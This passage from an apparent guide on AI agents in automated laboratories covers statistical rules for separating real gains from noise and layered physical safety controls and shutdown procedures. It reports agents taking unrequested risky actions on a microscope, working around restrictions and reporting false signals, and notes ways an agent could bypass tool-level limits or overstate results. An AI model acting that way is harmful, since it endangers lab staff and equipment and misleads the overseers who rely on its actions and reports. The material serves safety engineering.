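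## Telling a real improvement from noise

The software should keep its best result no matter who ends the campaign, but the best result of a long search is usually partly luck. Suppose the chemist's current recipe yields 78% on average, and repeat runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. This variation between unchanged repeats is called the noise floor. If she tries 20 changes that make no difference, the best of the 20 will measure about 81.7% on average, but a repeat of that run would average 78%.

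### Why a loop that keeps every gain collects luck

The more variants an agent tries, the better the best one is likely to look, even if none is a real improvement. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 20 such variants is expected to look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. For a person who tries five by hand, the figure is only about 1.2.

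Averaging several copies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign, a plate usually held four copies each of 78 mixtures, and identical wells typically varied by 17% once staff had improved the stocks. If that figure is a standard deviation, the average of four wells varies by about 8.5%, and the best of 78 equally good mixtures would look about 20% better than average. The campaign's record cost came from separate tubes that staff ran by hand, which is better evidence than the best well on a plate.

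Luck causes more errors when each experiment builds on the last. Suppose a loop measures a starting recipe once, then tries 100 worthless changes in turn and keeps any that beats the best score so far. The tenth change has a one-in-eleven chance of setting a record, and over all 100 the loop will keep about four. It can also keep slightly harmful changes this way. Each lucky record is harder to beat, so the loop may then reject a real improvement.

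In the system described in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, every agent starts from the champion, the best version found so far. Promoting a version to champion by mistake therefore distorts every later comparison. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) call this champion pollution.

### The AutoScientists rule

AutoScientists is a team of agents, nine by default, that propose, criticize and run computational experiments. In one test, the agents modified a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score measured how well the trained model predicted unseen text. Training depends on random numbers generated from a number called the seed, so the same program scores slightly differently with each seed.

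The software compares each change with the champion and applies one of three rules:

- If the gain is more than twice the noise floor, it accepts the change.
- If the gain is smaller, it runs the change again with a new seed and accepts it if both runs beat the champion.
- If there is no gain, it rejects the change.

A small gain is confirmed if one more run beats the champion by any margin. Suppose the agents try 50 worthless changes against a champion whose score is exactly right. Each change has a 2.3% chance of beating the champion by more than twice the noise floor, which is enough to pass without a rerun. It has a 47.7% chance of a smaller gain, and half of the changes with smaller gains will beat the champion again on the rerun. In total 26% pass, or about 13 of the 50. Accepting every apparent gain without a rerun would let through about 25, so the rerun only halves the number of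 false improvements.

If luck made the champion's recorded score better than its true score by one noise floor, only about one of the 50 worthless changes passes. But a real improvement of one noise floor then passes 26% of the time, instead of 73% when the recorded score is accurate.

AutoScientists accepted seven of 93 changes (about 7.5%) when it started from a champion that earlier agents had already tuned. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting champion, not a new idea. The acceptance rate is well below 26%, which suggests that most of the changes were harmful or that the champion's recorded score was hard to beat.

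Over those 93 experiments, the score improved by 0.0047, nearly seven times the noise floor of about 0.0007. Taking the best of 93 runs would produce a gain of roughly 2.5 times the noise floor by luck alone, so much of the total gain is probably real. But the average accepted change improved the score by only about the noise floor, so we can't tell from the scores alone which changes helped.

Rerunning with a new seed also won't expose every lucky result. The software scored all the versions on the same held-out text, so some changes may help only on that text. A laboratory has the same problem when it tunes a recipe on one batch of enzyme.

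Gao and colleagues' software needs no extra experiments to measure noise, because it estimates the noise floor from the pairs of runs that the rule already produces. It starts estimating after three pairs and fixes the value after five. At that point, the true noise floor could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Ten repeats of a single version narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

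### Ten fresh runs for the finalists

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use a much stricter test but apply it to fewer candidates. Their agent tuned the training of small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft had to reach a target in one problem and dock without entering a forbidden zone in the other.

During its search, the agent tested each configuration with a single run. After it stopped, the software reran the leading configurations with fresh seeds and reported each one's average over ten runs, not its best run. The software measured the noise floor by running a baseline configuration with ten seeds. To pass, a configuration's average had to beat the baseline's by at least twice the noise floor, and every run had to meet the safety requirements.

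Rerunning the configurations with new random seeds changed which one came out best on both problems. In docking, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but ten new runs of the same configuration averaged 0.61. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied less, so the software chose it. In the other problem, a configuration whose best run missed the target by 0.094 metres ranked below a more reproducible one that missed by 0.101 metres on average.

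The chosen configurations beat the baseline by 15 times the noise floor in the first problem and 5.2 times in docking, so the agent had clearly found an improvement in both. The fresh runs were most useful for choosing among several good candidates.

The study also shows that noise can depend on the settings. In the target problem, the standard deviation was 0.26 metres for the baseline but 0.007 metres for the chosen configuration. When the software undid the agent's edits one at a time, four of them seemed to make no difference. Undoing all four together raised the average miss from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. This increase of 0.091 metres is about a third of the baseline's standard deviation, but 13 times that of the chosen configuration. A laboratory should therefore measure its noise again near the best settings before it compares the finalists.

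Jain and Linares ran one campaign per problem, so their results don't show how much the agent's search itself depends on luck. Both studies were also entirely computational. Running a new seed takes only computing time, whereas repeating a laboratory experiment uses up material.

The table compares four rules, assuming that noise is normally distributed and the current champion's score is known exactly. The third rule is an invented compromise. The last applies the aerospace threshold to every change, although the study applied it only to the leading configurations.

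| Rule | Worthless changes accepted, out of 50 | Chance of accepting a real gain of two noise floors | Runs needed for 50 worthless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep anything that looks better | 25 | 98% | 50 |
| AutoScientists | 13 | 97% | About 74 |
| Rerun anything that looks better four times; accept if the new runs average at least one noise floor better | 0.6 | 96% | About 150 |
| Run every change ten times; accept an average gain of two noise floors | Almost none | 50% | 500 |

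Rerunning each apparent improvement four times removes nearly all the false ones and keeps nearly all the large real ones. The average must leave out the first run, because the software selected the change for doing well in that run.

### Checking the evidence after every test

A chemist may want to look at the evidence after each test and stop once it is convincing, instead of fixing the number of repeats in advance. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If she tests a worthless recipe five times, independently, the chance that at least one p-value will be below 0.05 is 23%, and with 20 tests it is 64%.

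Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system in which agents can keep testing a claim without this inflation. It converts each p-value into a measure of evidence called an e-value:

e = 0.5 / √p

The software multiplies the e-values together and accepts the claim when the product reaches 1 divided by the permitted error rate. For a 5% error rate, it stops at 20. Three independent tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 would give:

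| p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 | About 28 |

The chemist can stop after the third test.

The method works like a series of fair bets. A player starts with $1 and stakes all her money on each test, which pays back the e-value for every dollar staked. If the recipe is worthless, each dollar staked returns at most $1 on average, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter when she stops.

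Unconvincing tests reduce the product. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, and a p-value of 1 halves the product. If the third test above had given a p-value of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the chemist would still have had to include it, and the running product would have fallen from 12.5 to 8.8.

Keeping the freedom to stop at any time means that stronger evidence is needed. A single test reaches 20 only if its p-value is 0.000625 or less. The chemist's product of 28 guarantees only an error rate of about 3.6%. If the chemist had committed to exactly three tests, Fisher's standard method of combining p-values would have given 0.0014 for the same results. A laboratory that can fix the number of repeats in advance will therefore usually need fewer of them.

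The guarantee also depends on three conditions:

- If the main claim is false, the effect that each test looks for must be absent too. Otherwise, a real but irrelevant effect could count as support.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything that came before, so the agent has to choose the test before it sees the data.
- The decision to stop can depend only on data already collected.

The run that first made a recipe look promising can't count as one of the tests, because its result is the reason for testing that recipe. The threshold of 20 applies to one claim at a time. If a laboratory tests 50 worthless recipes at that threshold, up to 2.5 may pass on average. Raising the threshold to 1,000 for each recipe keeps the chance of any false success to at most 5%.

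Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on existing datasets, mostly in biology and the social sciences, not on new laboratory experiments. They scrambled some of the data so that no real relationships remained, and set the permitted error rate at 10%. POPPER confirmed 8 to 10% of the false claims, depending on the dataset, and 58 to 64% of the true ones. With Fisher's method in place of its e-values, it confirmed 17 to 31% of the false claims.

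The formula can't compensate for bad tests. In POPPER, a second model normally checks that each proposed test is relevant to the claim. Without this check, POPPER wrongly confirmed up to 34% of false claims, and with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it wrongly confirmed 78% on one dataset. Newer models may do better, but the causes of these errors are still worth checking for. In an analysis of POPPER's errors, 36% came from misinterpreted p-values and 17% from tests that didn't follow from the claim.

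A high e-value shows that a gain is probably real, but it doesn't show that more experiments are worth their cost, so the campaign still needs a stop rule based on cost.

### Mistakes that survive repetition

Repeating a measurement helps only when the error is random. If a sensor reads 3 points too high, every repeat will too. Finding such an error requires a control, an extra measurement whose result should differ if the claim is true.

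*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. One target protein was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. In each of three rounds, the laboratory made about 1,000 candidates, mixed them with beads coated in myoglobin and sequenced the strands that stuck.

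| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands at least twice as common after the pulldown | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| New designs that bound myoglobin, after correction for bare beads | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Binders that recognized only myoglobin | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

The share of strands that stuck nearly doubled in the second round, a success by the first measure alone. But the laboratory also tested the strands on bare beads and other proteins, and 72 of the 89 binders in this comparison stuck to at least one of these as well. Almost all of those 72 were G-quadruplexes, a compact fold that sticks to many surfaces. The laboratory had measured each pool in triplicate, but more repeats wouldn't have revealed the problem, because these strands would have stuck each time.

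The choice of control mattered too. No random DNA sequence counted as a hit in any round. This showed that the test didn't accept just any DNA, but it didn't show that the successful strands recognized myoglobin.

An agent worked out the cause from the sequencing data without human help. For the third round, the agents moved most of the designs to other shapes, and the share of binders that recognized only myoglobin recovered. Controls can therefore guide the next round as well as prevent a false claim.

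The disputed materials from the A-Lab in Berkeley involved a different kind of repeatable mistake. The robots had made real powders, but there was disagreement about what the powders were. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the reported products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. They found that automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions had also given each element its own place in the crystal, but elements can share places, which often produces a known compound.

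Making the same powder again would have produced the same pattern and probably the same mistake. Checking the claims required a specialist to examine the X-ray analysis and a search for known compounds that could explain each pattern. Because those checks were left until after publication, the *Nature* paper had to be corrected.

An agent can also make mistakes when it writes up its results. For example, it might have to match a 10-point gain that chemists have already achieved. If its best recipe gains only 1 point, its report might still call the recipe a success.

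Google Research's *Science One Framework* identifies two faults that an audit can look for in AI-written papers: scores that can't be reproduced by rerunning the code, and method descriptions that don't match the code. A laboratory can check for both by repeating the final recipe and comparing the written method with the instrument's log. Software should also copy the numbers in a report directly from the results table, so that the agent can't round a small gain up to a large one.

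### A procedure for a small campaign

Suppose the chemist has material for 60 runs. She should first repeat her current recipe about ten times to measure how much its results vary. The repeats should cover the days, batches and instruments that the campaign will use, because four samples from one bottle, measured side by side, may agree closely and still all be wrong.

A large noise floor may have a fixable cause. In VERID's dye-dilution test, the partly blocked pipette tips also caused wide differences between duplicate samples. Delley and colleagues report that these differences almost disappeared once the agent raised the tips. Halving the noise cuts the number of repeats needed by three quarters, so such a repair can help more than a better search.

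Before seeing any results, the chemist should also decide on the smallest gain worth having, because a statistically convincing effect can still be too small to use. In the aptamer study, Cutts and colleagues tested eight designs for another protein, thrombin, one at a time. The entirely new designs bound thrombin, but at least seven times more weakly than designs adapted from known aptamers.

The smallest useful gain determines how many repeats she needs. With a 5% risk of accepting a recipe that is no better and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, she needs about four runs each of the old and new recipes if the gain is twice the noise floor. She needs 13 of each if the gain equals the noise floor, and 50 of each if it is half the noise floor. She has only 60 runs in total, and that last comparison would take 100, so there is no point in searching for gains that small.

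If her noise floor is 2 points and the smallest useful gain is 4, she could divide the runs like this:

| Runs | Use |
|---|---|
| 10 | Repeat the current recipe to measure the noise floor |
| 32 | Search for better recipes |
| 8 | Run each of the two best candidates four more times |
| 4 | Repeat the current recipe alongside the candidates |
| 6 | Run controls, such as a known standard and a mixture without catalyst |

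The software should reserve the last 18 runs so that the agent can't use them for searching. It should test the candidates and the current recipe in random order, so that instrument drift affects both. A candidate passes if its four new runs average at least 2.3 points more than the current recipe's four new runs. A candidate that is no better than the current recipe has a 5% chance of passing, and one that is truly 4 points better has an 88% chance. If the finalists' runs vary much more than the first ten runs did, the chemist needs more repeats before she decides.

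The agent can apply these rules to routine results without asking, but a person should review the evidence in four situations:

- A control fails, or repeats disagree by much more than the noise floor.
- The agent wants to discard a measurement or change how the software calculates the score.
- A result would change the campaign's direction or commit a large part of the remaining budget.
- The laboratory is about to make a claim outside its own walls, especially that something is new.

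An agent can help with the diagnosis, as in the myoglobin screen, but its first explanation may be wrong, as in the dye test.

The reviewer needs to see every repeat and control, and how many candidates the agent tried. A 4-point gain is twice the noise floor in this campaign. It would be fairly strong evidence from one planned run, but the best of 32 recipes with no real effect would typically show about the same gain by chance. For a claim of novelty, the reviewer should be a specialist who had no part in the campaign and can examine the raw data.

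## Preventing dangerous physical actions and halting equipment

A laboratory can correct a false finding by repeating the experiment, but it can't undo an injury, and a broken instrument may take months to replace. Agents don't follow safety instructions reliably enough, so something other than the model has to block dangerous commands and bring the equipment to a safe state when a run goes wrong.

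### Why an instruction is not a barrier

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it on a flexible lever called a cantilever. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected agents to a real microscope through a system called AILA. They gave four models 100 tasks each, with three attempts per task. In one task, they asked GPT-4o only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip, which they considered potentially risky. They call such unrequested actions sleepwalking and saw them in other models too.

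GPT-4o failed to follow its instructions in 5.7% of its 300 attempts, or about 17. Not all of these failures were dangerous, since in some GPT-4o did extra work but still got a correct result. The wording of a request also affected how much of a task GPT-4o completed, so a safety instruction that works in one prompt may not work in another.

The researchers then reserved sensitive operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, for trained people and withheld the documentation for those operations from the agent. This makes a dangerous command harder for the agent to find, but only the microscope's controller can block one that the agent guesses. It also wouldn't have prevented the tip movement, because moving the tip is an ordinary operation that the agent needs for most experiments. A better protection would depend on the state of the equipment. For example, the controller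 could block commands to lower the tip until someone confirmed that the new cantilever was in place.

That study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, but they still don't always follow them. Anthropic's October 2026 report describes cases of Claude working around restrictions, although these involved websites, not instruments.

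Better reasoning doesn't improve every judgement either. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent models on data from diamond defects that act as magnetic sensors. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suspected a hidden calibration error in 17, 21 and 55 of 100 runs. But they also reported a signal in 7%, 44% and 46% of the measurements that contained none. Requiring them to calculate the expected signal first kept this figure below 4% for every model and setting. These tests measured scientific judgement rather than obedience, but an agent that reports a false signal may follow all its instructions and still take the wrong next step.

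### Layers between the agent and the hardware

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. It recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator and placing several controls between it and the hardware, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The table applies these recommendations to a chemist's reactor, using invented examples.

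| Layer | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in firmware or the control system | The controller won't set the heater above 110 °C | The reaction produces its own heat |
| A short list of permitted commands | The agent can run an approved recipe but can't operate the valves directly | It runs the wrong recipe |
| One controller at a time | The pump rejects the agent's commands while a technician is using it | Someone turns a valve by hand |
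| Refusal by default | A missing temperature reading blocks heating | The reading is present but wrong |
| Human confirmation | A person approves the first addition of a reactive chemical | The person approves without looking |
| Operator override | A button stops the feed, whoever is in control | Nobody is in the room |

Du and colleagues want to put limits on movement, speed, exposure and combinations of settings in firmware (the software built into a device) or in the control system whenever possible. A limit in the agent's own tools is weaker, because a script that connects to the instrument by another route would bypass it.

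The list of permitted commands can be short if each command covers a whole procedure. An agent that needs an image can supply a location and a step size, while fixed code moves the motors, opens the shutter and collects the data. A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system can then make every channel read-only except the few that the procedure has to change, and the agent's code cannot remove that restriction.

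Two commands that are each safe alone can be dangerous together, so only one user or program should control an instrument at a time. BAIT MCP, a server that passes agents' requests to instruments at the facility, enforces this in software. The agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the control system refuses any command to move the motor because moves and scans share a single slot.

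Du and colleagues point out two gaps in this protection. The server controls only the commands that pass through its own queue, so it can't stop a second program or a person from moving the motor directly. It also has no approval step, because its designers left approval to the software that runs the agent. If that software has no approval step either, the agent can move hardware without anyone reviewing the command. A laboratory that combines parts from different suppliers should therefore find out which part, if any, includes an approval step.

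Some equipment is hard to divide into separate zones. The accelerator that supplies the facility's X-rays has one control system with a few million channels, and every experiment depends on it. The agent mostly just reads data there. The software checks any change against a list of allowed channels, each with its own limits, and the facility currently restricts changes to well-defined measurement procedures.

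These recommendations come from running agents at one large facility, not from a test of how many dangerous commands each layer stops. A small laboratory may lack a control system that can enforce locks or channel limits, but it can still buy a separate temperature cut-out with its own sensor, which will switch off a heater even if the main thermometer and all the software are wrong.

### A fixed program that checks every request

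Isogawa and colleagues' diamond experiments show how some of these layers work together. The agent runs on one computer and the instruments on another, and the agent has no access to the instrument drivers. To make a measurement, it submits a request, which an ordinary program called a verifier checks in three ways:

- No other job is running or waiting.
- Every number is within its permitted range.
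- The request obeys the hardware safety rules.

If the request passes the checks, the software puts a job file in a shared folder. The control computer runs the job and returns the data. The agent can also design new measurement sequences, which go through the same checks. It can read the control code, but a person must approve any change to it.

The agent completed three projects this way, which took between 6 and 22 hours. Two needed no human input after the original request. When one measurement failed and the sensor's signal became weak, the agent concluded it had lost track of the defect, scanned the area again and found another. The fixed checks therefore left it free to recover from an ordinary problem.

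The verifier couldn't detect scientifically unsound measurements. In the third project, the agent set the microwave frequency from the lowest measured point instead of a fitted curve. This could leave a small calibration error that affected later results, and the agent recognized the possibility only after a person pointed it out. The frequency was permitted, so the verifier did not refuse it.

All three projects had the same scientific aim, so they show that an agent can work productively through a verifier, but they don't show how well the verifier would withstand dangerous requests. A laboratory that copies the design should also prevent the agent from putting files in the shared folder directly, since that could bypass the checks.

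### Permitted commands can start dangerous reactions

The operational checks described so far establish that the equipment can carry out a command and that the agent has permission to send it. A chemical or biological hazard check assesses what the materials will do once the command is carried out. The oxidant screen had no hazard check. Liu and colleagues suggest adding one before a person approves a campaign's limits, and name El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent, as a system that could provide it.

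Suppose the chemist's reactor is at 80 °C and she is adding a reagent that releases 200 kilojoules (kJ) as it reacts. The contents need 2 kJ to warm by one degree. The mixture starts to decompose above 110 °C, and the vessel may burst above 150 °C. If the agent adds all the reagent at once and cooling can't keep up, the temperature could rise by

200 kJ ÷ 2 kJ per °C = 100 °C

to 180 °C. The reagent, the amount and the pump speed might all be within their permitted ranges.

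Adding the reagent over 30 minutes releases heat at an average of 111 watts, which a cooling system that can remove 150 watts can handle. Adding it over 15 minutes releases an average of 222 watts, which exceeds that capacity. A useful limit would therefore cover the rate of addition, the temperature and the available cooling together.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, illustrates the same problem. An AI planner orders a whole dose of catalyst to be added at once, and a simulation predicts that the temperature will reach 300 °C. The software rejects the command, and the planner revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The account doesn't name the reaction, and the method depends on a good simulation. According to the paper, new reactions may need cautious assumptions until someone has measured how much heat they release.

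*Safe-SDL* also describes a filter that corrects commands while the equipment is running. It uses a control barrier function, a formula for how close the system is to a limit. For the chemist's temperature limit, a simple version is

permitted heating rate = γ × (110 °C − current temperature)

where γ determines how cautiously the system approaches the limit. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor can warm by 3 °C a minute at 80 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 100 °C and not at all at 110 °C. If the agent asks for 5 °C a minute at 80 °C, the filter reduces this to 3 °C, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

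The mathematical guarantee holds only if the equipment can always do what the formula requires. If the reaction is heating itself by 4 °C a minute with the heater off and the cooling at full power, no command will keep the temperature within the limit. The laboratory has to prevent this by limiting how much unreacted reagent the vessel can contain.

The paper supports its framework mainly by analysing existing systems and benchmarks. This is better evidence that the problem exists than that the full framework solves it. The paper lists overheated reactions, robot collisions and incompatible reagents among the incidents laboratories have reported, but gives no indication of how often they happen.

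Lists of forbidden combinations, like the one Delley and colleagues use in their dry runs, catch simpler hazards. The ChemCrow system checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and warns about explosives. A list can't cover a hazard that nobody has entered, and it may miss one that depends on temperature or concentration.

An agent with a camera might notice some hazards that aren't in the records. *LABSHIELD* (2026) benchmarks how well such agents perceive hazards, reason about them and plan safe work, and it describes helping agents recognize subtle hazards as the next task. Until agents can do this reliably, a camera is useful for raising an alarm, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an experiment is safe.

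Biological work needs different checks. Someone has to identify the organism or genetic material, decide what containment it requires and confirm that the room provides it. The instruction "maintain sterile technique" is too vague for a robot, which needs separate steps for cleaning surfaces, handling tools and controlling airflow. *Safe-SDL* recommends combining these procedures with air filters and pressure differences between rooms, and suspending work when particle counts or microbial samples exceed a limit. A microbial sample can take a day or more to grow, so it may reveal a leak only after the experiment has finished.

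For both kinds of hazard, a qualified person should assess the materials, the largest amounts and the likely faults before the first run. The agent can then work within the assessed ranges, but any new material or larger scale should trigger another assessment.

### Four ways to halt

A button marked "stop" could do any of the following.

| Halt | What it does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new work | Accepts no more requests, but lets current work continue | The agent keeps sending pointless requests |
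| Finish the current step | Completes one action, then stops | A needle is inside a vial |
| Hold | Stops adding material and heat, but keeps stirring, cooling and ventilation on | The temperature is rising unexpectedly |
| Emergency stop | Immediately stops the dangerous movement or energy source | A robot arm is about to hit someone |

People in the laboratory need to know what each stop button does. In Liu and colleagues' system, "Stop" cancels the agent's current turn, while "E-STOP" blocks new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent until someone releases the E-STOP. Neither button interrupts an injection that has already started. This is reasonable for a liquid chromatograph, but a visitor who saw a robot arm moving towards a colleague would expect a button marked E-STOP to stop the arm.

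Liu and colleagues did not use either control during the physical campaign, and they have not tested a case in which a dangerous condition triggers a pause and a call to a person, who then decides whether to resume or end the campaign. Like a reduced budget, a stop has to apply to jobs already in the queue. Otherwise, a full queue of 20 injections could keep the instrument running for five hours after someone had stopped the agent.

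International machinery standards are more specific. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 brings them to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after a controlled stop. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only category 0 or 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment. It also requires that an emergency stop creates no additional hazard and that resetting the button doesn't restart the machine.

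A robot arm is usually safe once it has stopped moving, but a chemical reaction continues after the motors stop. A laboratory therefore needs to define a safe state for each piece of equipment and each stage of the work, and it can't assume that switching everything off is safe.

### Halting a heated, stirred reaction

Suppose the agent's computer fails when three quarters of the reagent is in the chemist's reactor. An amount equal to 40% of the full dose has not yet reacted and can still release 80 kJ, enough to heat the contents by 40 °C.

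Cutting all power would turn off the heater and the feed pump, as the chemist wants, but also the stirrer and the coolant pump. Without stirring and cooling, less heat would escape, and the contents could rise from 80 to 120 °C, above the temperature at which they start to decompose. Decomposition could then release more heat and gas. The thermometer might also lose power, so nobody would see the temperature rising.

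A safer halt for this reaction has four steps:

1. Close the feed valve and stop the feed pump.
2. Turn off the heater.
3. Keep the stirrer, cooling, ventilation and temperature sensors running.
4. Hold this state until the temperature is low and steady and a chemist has confirmed that no significant amount of unreacted reagent remains.

The order matters because increasing the cooling while the feed is still running may slow the reaction and let more unreacted reagent build up. A low temperature alone is not enough to end the hold, because unreacted reagent may remain and could react when someone warms the vessel again.

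A controller next to the reactor should be able to carry out these steps without the agent or the network. It can use a watchdog timer, which starts the halt if a regular signal from the supervising software stops arriving. The steps also need to work in a power cut, when a spring can close the feed valve and a battery can keep the stirrer and coolant pump running. To relieve excess pressure, *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves or rupture disks, which open at a set pressure without any command or power.

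The best protection is to make the worst case less severe. If the feed bottle holds only a quarter of the reagent, and a person refills it after checking that the previous portion has reacted, each portion can release at most 50 kJ. Even if all cooling failed, the temperature would reach only about 105 °C, which is below the mixture's decomposition temperature. The chemist has to refill the bottle three times, which makes unattended work harder, but the protection doesn't depend on a simulation, a sensor or the agent.

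Different faults need different responses. If the stirrer has an electrical fault, someone may have to cut its power even though the reaction needs stirring. In a fire, people should leave and follow the building's emergency plan. In biological work, cutting all power could stop the fan that keeps contaminated air inside a safety cabinet, so the fan usually stays on in the safe state. The person who knows the equipment should write down these exceptions before the run.

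OSHA's process-safety rule requires plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to have written emergency shutdown procedures. These must state when a shutdown is necessary and assign it to qualified operators. Few laboratories are large enough for the rule to apply, but any laboratory can use it as a model and write one page stating when a shutdown is necessary and which qualified people will carry it out.

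### Who gets the alert, and what happens if nobody answers

Some dangers develop too quickly for an alert to help. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Even when a reaction is slower, the person on call may be asleep. The controller should therefore start the hold before sending the alert.

The first alert should go to someone who understands the experiment and can reach the laboratory or direct someone who is already there. It should include what triggered the halt, the current temperature and whether it is rising, what is still running, and what the person must not do. An error code alone, such as "Reactor error 14", would delay the response.

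The deadline for an answer depends on how long the safe state will last. Suppose the chemist's backup battery can run the stirrer and coolant pump for two hours. The system could call her immediately, a trained colleague after 10 minutes, and the site's emergency contact after 30. If the temperature keeps rising during the hold, the system should call all three at once. These times leave at least 90 minutes for someone to arrive before the battery runs out. If the nearest trained person lives two hours away, the laboratory shouldn't run this reaction overnight.

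If nobody answers, the equipment should stay in the safe state, or move to a safer one if it can't maintain the first. Silence should never count as permission to continue. The system can resend an alert, but it shouldn't let the agent approve its own restart just because a deadline has passed.

Too many alerts cause the same fatigue as too many approval requests. *Safe-SDL* therefore recommends hiding routine messages so that unusual events stand out. A full waste bottle can usually wait until morning if the software has stopped the pump, so it should not set off the same alarm as an overheating reactor.

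The system must also detect when its monitoring has failed. Du and colleagues make this point about agents that maintain computer networks, where a program may keep running after it stops receiving useful observations. In a laboratory, a temperature reading that hasn't changed by even a hundredth of a degree for an hour may mean that the sensor has stopped updating. The control software should treat an old reading as missing.

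### Checks before resuming

After a halt, it is dangerous to assume that the last recorded state is correct. If an agent sends a command to add 10 millilitres of reagent and the network fails before it gets a reply, the pump may have added all, part or none of it. If the agent sends the command again, the vessel could receive 20 millilitres in total. Du and colleagues recommend checking with the service that carries out the commands before resubmitting one, and not treating a request to cancel as proof that the work has stopped. In this case, the chemist can also weigh the reagent bottle to check how much was added.

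Before the work resumes, a person should check five things:

- **The cause.** Someone has found the fault and repaired it. If a sensor caused a false alarm, a second instrument has confirmed the true value.
- **The equipment.** Valves, pumps and temperatures match the software's record, and nobody has left a safety device switched off.
- **The materials.** The mixture is still suitable for the next step. It may have decomposed, separated or gone on reacting during the hold.
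- **The commands.** The software has cleared old jobs from the queue, and a new preview starts from the measured state.
- **The authority.** The person who approves the restart understands the hazard, and everyone near the equipment knows that it is about to move or heat up.

Restarting the stirrer needs particular care. If it stopped while the feed was running, the reagent may have formed a separate layer. Restarting at full speed would mix the layers and could release most of the remaining heat at once. The chemist may have to cool the vessel further, restart the stirrer slowly or discard the batch, so a general-purpose "resume" button isn't enough. OSHA's rule likewise requires written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown.

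Resetting the stop should only make a restart possible. A separate command should then start the first step, preferably with a person watching. If the laboratory learns from the halt that a limit was wrong, it should correct the limit and repeat the hazard assessment before the agent continues.

The laboratory should rehearse all of this before the first real campaign, with water in the vessel instead of reactive chemicals. The team can press each stop button during a run, disconnect the network, unplug the agent's computer and cut the mains power. For each test, they should record how long the feed took to stop, whether the stirrer and cooling stayed on, who received the alert and how quickly that person answered. Tests with water can reveal a valve that stays open or an alert that goes to someone who has left the laboratory, though they can't show how a real reaction behaves.
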